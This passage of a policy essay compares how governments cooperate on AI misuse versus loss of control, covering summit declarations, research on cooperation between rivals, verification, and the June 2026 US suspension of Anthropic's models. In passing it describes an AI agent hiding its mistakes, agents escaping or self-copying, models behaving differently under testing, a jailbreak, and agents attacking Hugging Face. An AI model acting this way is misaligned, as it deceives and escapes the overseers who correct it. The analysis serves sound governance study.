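A small change in the last factor could matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that governments defuse 95 per cent of dangerous escalations. If faster weapons and convincing fake videos cut that to 90 per cent, the share they fail to defuse doubles from 5 to 10 per cent.

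Kempkey and colleagues also suggest three ways in which a smaller war could contribute to loss of control. A government under attack may deploy a system before testing it properly. If the government is short of officers and officials, it may let the system make decisions that people would normally make. Fighting also makes it harder to notice that a system is misbehaving, or to intervene. For example, a government that has lost half its supply officers might put an AI agent in charge of fuel and ammunition. If the agent began to hide its mistakes, the people most able to notice would be at the front.

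Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work. All of it depends on smaller powers obtaining highly capable AI. The effect could also be the opposite, because commanders want weapons they can rely on, and AI could help outsiders monitor a conflict. Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that smaller wars raise the danger of terrorism, mainly because fighters learn practical skills in them.

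An AI declaration cannot stop a war in Sudan, but it could set conditions for wartime deployment, for instance that a person must be able to take back any task given to an agent. The Paris Call's promises on shutdown come from developers, who may have no access to a model that an army runs on its own machines.

### Whether agreement required a short list

One reply to all these objections is that a short list of shared dangers made agreement possible. Governments disagree about surveillance, weapons and the power of companies, but none of them wants terrorists to have a pathogen or an AI agent to run beyond anyone's control. At Bletchley, governments agreed to identify AI safety risks of shared concern, as Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reports, and both the United States and China endorsed the text.

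The Paris summit of February 2025 seems to support this argument. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed its statement. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Nedbalost, země by to neměly podepsat*, Max Tegmark said the leaked draft looked designed to antagonise both governments. He said it would offend the Americans by discussing diversity, gender and disinformation, and the British by ignoring what governments had agreed about risk at Bletchley.

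The New Delhi declaration is evidence against the argument, since it covers a broad agenda and both the United States and China endorsed it. Neither country had signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call when they came out, although both texts concentrate on dangers that everyone supposedly shares. The military summits covered a single subject and still lost signatures when the text became more specific. Governments seem to care less about how many topics a declaration covers than about whether it contains something they oppose or requires something of them.

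The reply also depends on the listed dangers being the ones most countries share. Only 28 countries and the EU endorsed the list at first. According to Noroeste, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. (His figure must include a few that had endorsed the New Delhi text.) The 111 countries had no say in which dangers went on the list.

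## How does the choice of category shape what governments do together?

A government that fears misuse tends to restrict who can use a model, while one that fears loss of control has more reason to share tests and warnings, even with a rival. The category has less influence on whether governments cooperate at all. In June 2026 the United States briefly cut off its own allies from two of the best available models because it feared misuse. Five months later, its treasury secretary expected to exchange testing practices with China.

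### What each risk requires of a rival

Two rival governments might both fear that a gang could make a pathogen with a chatbot's help, which would benefit neither government. Each can tell its own developers to add safeguards, check customers' identities and close suspicious accounts, and can send its own police after gang members at home. The governments need each other mainly for arrests and evidence abroad, and they can exchange names and server logs without revealing much about their models. Technical cooperation is more awkward because joint tests would reveal which steps in making a pathogen are hard.

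If the suspected attacker is the rival government itself, most of the shared interest disappears. Each side wants the other to have weaker models and to know less about its defences, so it adopts export controls, improves its security and works with its allies. The two governments can still promise restraint, as states did when they banned biological weapons, but neither can easily tell whether the other is keeping its promise.

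No one benefits from an agent that can't be switched off, regardless of which country's company built it. Even rival governments therefore have a reason to share tests, agree on shutdown mechanisms and warn each other of incidents. However, an agent that its operators can rely on is also more useful to an army.

Slowing development is the hardest remedy for governments to adopt together. If two countries both hold back their next models for six months, neither falls behind the other and both have more time to improve their tests. If only one does, it loses six months of progress and the other country's model still arrives on time. Each government would therefore want proof that the other had stopped, which would require far more access than a telephone hotline does.

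| | Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Misuse by a state | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares an interest in stopping it | nearly every government | the target and its allies | nearly every government |
| Likely remedies | safeguards, access limits, police cooperation | export controls, stronger defences, promises of restraint | shared tests, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts, capability thresholds, perhaps slower development |
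| What a rival would learn | suspects' names; in joint tests, the hard steps of an attack | how well the target can detect and resist attacks | how an agent got out and how to stop it; for a slowdown, what each country is training and where |

Governments may also give priority to misuse because it is easier to understand. Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control can seem less well proven than risks with a simpler chain of causes, even when the danger is comparable, and they want regulators to take this into account. Ministers who don't do so will turn first to access limits and export controls.

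### Research that rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assessed four areas of technical work. They looked for four ways in which cooperation could backfire:

- The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its harmful abilities.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
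- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

Bucknall and colleagues judged protocols and research on verification to be less difficult areas for rivals to cooperate on. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as how to set a capability threshold, what counts as an AI incident, or how to protect a model's parameters from theft. Rivals who write them together reveal little, because they mostly record what both already know. The main danger is that a country shapes a standard to suit its own industry. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors have done this at the International Telecommunication Union, though they consider it the exception.

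Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. It teaches a rival little about how to build AI. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its hardware and security, and a rival that helped design the checks might leave a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

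Governments take a risk when they share computing infrastructure, because a computer that one government lends for safety research can also be used to train a dangerous AI system. Software for running tests is safer to share.

Governments promise to work together on evaluations more often than on anything else, but evaluations are also among the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. To find out the worst a model can do, testers must get it to perform at its best, and the techniques they use may also improve it at other tasks. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants to build that ability a score to aim for.

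Most of Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning favours cooperation on loss of control rather than misuse, although they did not sort their findings into those categories. The tests they consider most sensitive measure how much AI helps with weapons and hacking. They see less danger in jointly evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI. They also think a state could share a technique that reliably stops AI from copying itself without approval, provided the technique reveals no commercial or security secrets. The two categories overlap, though, because an agent that escapes has to break into something, so a full test of escape is partly a test of hacking.

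In an encouraging precedent for sharing safety technology, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries could see the benefit, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Governments might be able to share a shutdown method for AI agents for the same reasons. But permissive action links are separate from the bomb, whereas developers often build safety into a model by training it, and training on people's ratings of a model's answers has made models both safer and more capable.

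Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks of cooperation in each area but left the benefits to later work. Cooperation in a low-risk area may bring little benefit, since two governments could agree on a perfect definition of an incident and be no safer. They wrote in April 2025, before models could break into hardened networks, so the cyber evaluations they considered are probably more sensitive now.

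Researchers have cooperated much more than governments. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has supplied more foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety than any other country. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries on AI and national security. The shared concerns he describes are AI-enabled cyber and biological risks, which are mostly risks of misuse. Rivals can evidently discuss misuse, at least by third parties.

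### Confidence-building measures

War on the Rocks describes the US-China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures. The model for them comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on measures that didn't require either side to like the other or give up weapons. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. In 1972 they agreed on ways to reduce the risk of crises at sea, and in 1987 they agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, whose role grew in 2013 to include cyber crises.

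Arms control requires more of governments and suits AI badly. Cheating is hard to detect because AI has so many civilian uses, and governments are reluctant to disclose what their systems can do. They also don't know what future advantage they would be giving up. Governments have little interest in such treaties in any case. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

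War on the Rocks also mentions an incident in spring 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, in which a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. Nobody had set out to misuse the system, and no agent had escaped human control. Officials had a reason to believe the report, and a call to the other side might have been the quickest way to find out that it was false.

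An incident channel needs little trust because the government that sends a warning reveals only that something has gone wrong, and the government that receives it can check part of the story in its own networks. But governments may know less about an AI incident than the navies in the Cold War comparison, which could see each other's ships. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI identified the agents as its own, so a government using the channel that week might have had nothing to report.

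Because these measures are voluntary, governments can easily drop them. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement with roots in 1975. War on the Rocks adds that negotiations can become an end in themselves, and that such measures are unlikely to deter a government that wants to attack. Regular reporting is still useful even when a government stops it. If Beijing had sent routine notices for two years and then stopped while an agent was attacking American banks, officials in Washington would have learned something from the silence.

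### What an atomic agency for AI would have to verify

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution proposed in the Call for Control to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews. IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, partly by measuring uranium and sealing its containers. These methods would be hard to apply to an AI model, because a copy weighs nothing and fits on a set of disks.

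Suppose governments agreed to stop training any model that could copy itself to new servers and keep running there. Inspectors would have to establish several things:

- Each country has declared all its large data centres and can account for its advanced chips.
- No company has hidden a training run, or understated the computing power it used.
- The model that testers examined is the one the company actually trained, and not a weaker version.
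- The tests brought out the model's real ability, even if it could tell that somebody was testing it.
- The company stopped after its model crossed the threshold.

The items about chips and computing power most resemble nuclear inspection, and researchers have made specific proposals for them. Bucknall and colleagues discuss hardware that records how a company uses its chips, with spot checks on chip shipments as a fallback. They describe this work as at an early stage, and the hardware would have to withstand tampering by its owner. Researchers are also working on ways to prove that an audit's reported results are accurate, or that a company trained a given model on a given set of data. Mathematical proof that a whole system will behave safely is much further off, particularly for language models and complex agents.

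Finding out what a model can really do requires evaluation, which is a different task from checking a claim. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluation harder for rivals to share. An agency that counted only chips could avoid evaluation, but an agency that acts on capability thresholds, as the Call for Control proposes, could not.

Countries can allow inspections and still keep secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew in advance what the others could see. Inspectors of AI data centres could similarly learn how much computing a centre had done without learning anything about the model. The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests while they were still rivals, which helped them reach agreements. Governments could start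 developing verification tools for AI long before they had a treaty.

An international inspection agency would do more to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse. Developers train frontier models in a small number of very large data centers, which inspectors can visit. A criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model needs only a rented server to run it, and inspectors will not know where that server is.

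The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, led by Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers argue that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding cross-border disasters. That is plausible, but a shared interest does not make a rule verifiable. One of their examples is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which they describe as a principle that the United States and China have already accepted. Inspectors could verify it only by examining a nuclear power's command system, and it is hard to imagine either country allowing that. The declarations of autumn 2026 contain no red line with a means of enforcement.

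### Joint testing among allies

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between coordination, in which governments pursue a common aim separately, and collaboration, in which they do the work together. They class the Seoul Ministerial Statement as coordination. By that standard, most of what governments have done about either risk since Bletchley is also coordination.

Joint testing is the main exception. The International Network has run a pilot exercise using two sets of testing software, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. In 2024 the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. If institutes run the same tests on the same software, a scientist in Nairobi can interpret a result from London without repeating the work. Joint testing would be especially valuable for languages that few of the institutes'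 staff speak.

We can learn little about rivals from the Network, because China was not among the ten countries and the EU that proposed it at Seoul. Its experience fits the judgement that evaluations are hard to share with a rival, since the governments that test together are mostly on good terms already. The Network also depends on whether a developer and its home government will let foreigners use the model, which the institutes do not control.

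### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, and about 50 organisations could use it to find and fix software flaws, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to either model, in any country, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic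 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the requirement the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had concentrated on chips and the tools that power AI.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. CNN identified Amazon as the partner that found it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

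Anthropic replied that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If so, the model added little risk, because an attacker could have used another one. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was right without the government's evidence.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that officials worried that military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. Misuse by states is the version of the risk that divides governments most. Yet Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order covered every foreigner, including cyber defenders in partner countries. Stan's *Trump rejects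 UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026) reports that Britain lobbied for an exemption and Washington told it there was "zero chance". More than 80 cyber security leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the order.

On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it removed the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to the US government. He kept the right to bring the restrictions back, according to DW.

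Fear of cross-border misuse led to a duty for Anthropic to report to Washington, but none of the reported terms requires it to tell any other government. If somebody used Fable to attack a hospital in Germany, officials in Berlin might have to wait for Washington or Anthropic to tell them.

Fear of misuse can both prompt cooperation and narrow it. The order cut off allied defenders for almost three weeks, but it also led to the G7's talks on "trusted partners". After the controls ended, Anthropic and the government continued a programme that the company had said would bring Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to an Axios report republished in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Allies got cooperation, but one government could withdraw it overnight. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that he wanted partners to apply similar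 standards together, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

The delay from such controls is also short. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, now a senior official at AISI, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the best ones.

Access to models remained a problem in September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on the 1st without first giving it to AISI for testing, although similar American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after lengthy talks. No public proof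 exists that Washington asked Anthropic to withhold the model from AISI. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so not all developers were withholding their models.

The case still shows that efforts to prevent misuse can make it harder to test for loss of control. A company or government that keeps a model from foreigners to prevent misuse also keeps it from the foreign scientists who would test whether it evades control. The British institute has some of the world's most experienced testers, but it could not examine the model before other organisations began to use it.

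The suspension may also do harm in the long term. European researchers called the suspension a wake-up call but disagreed about how to respond, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint European effort, like Airbus, to build models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade pressure. If Europe takes Kutyniok's approach, it will depend less on Washington, but more laboratories will be training frontier models, and any of them could lose control of an agent.

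### Whether interests come first

A sceptic would say that the categories matter less than they seem to, because governments first decide what they want, such as a technical lead or influence over foreign companies, and then name whichever risk justifies it.

The June suspension supports the sceptic's case. If Washington had worried only about Chinese and Russian spies, it could have exempted Britain, whose institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards. Axios describes the restrictions as part of a transactional approach in which allies must show how they can help the United States win the AI race. European governments joined an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains while Washington was still restricting their access to models.

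The government may also have been acting on a grudge against Anthropic. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had responded by putting it on a supply chain blacklist. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so a grudge cannot be the whole explanation.

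The record of signatures also supports the sceptic. The United States endorsed misuse and loss of control as shared dangers in 2023, under Biden, but did not sign the Paris Call, which names the same dangers, in 2026, under Trump. The comparison is imperfect because the Paris Call contains more demands, but the change of government explains the difference better than any change in the risks. China has asked for human control of AI since 2023, yet it had not signed the Call for Control when leaders released it. If a shared fear of losing control were enough, both powers should have found that text easy to sign.

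The category explains other cases better. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Three days later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions. The two governments were as suspicious of each other on the second date as on the first. They restricted what could strengthen their rival and talked about a danger from which neither could benefit. The Cold War gift of permissive action links follows the same pattern.

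The sceptic is right that interests explain the Shenzhen understanding, since Washington gave up nothing by agreeing to it. But the promise was easy to make partly because of its subject. Preventing an accidental war requires a telephone and some restraint, while preventing a rival from misusing AI requires disclosing secrets, allowing inspections or accepting a ban. Interests therefore seem to decide which governments will sign something, and the category affects how much they can then do together before one of them has to reveal too much.

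Incidents that could fall into either category will be the hardest cases for both views. If an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and breaks into an American bank, the US government can call it an accident and use the incident channel, or call it an attack and impose sanctions. A government that puts interests first will tend to call an escape an accident if it came from its own laboratory and an attack if it came from a rival's.
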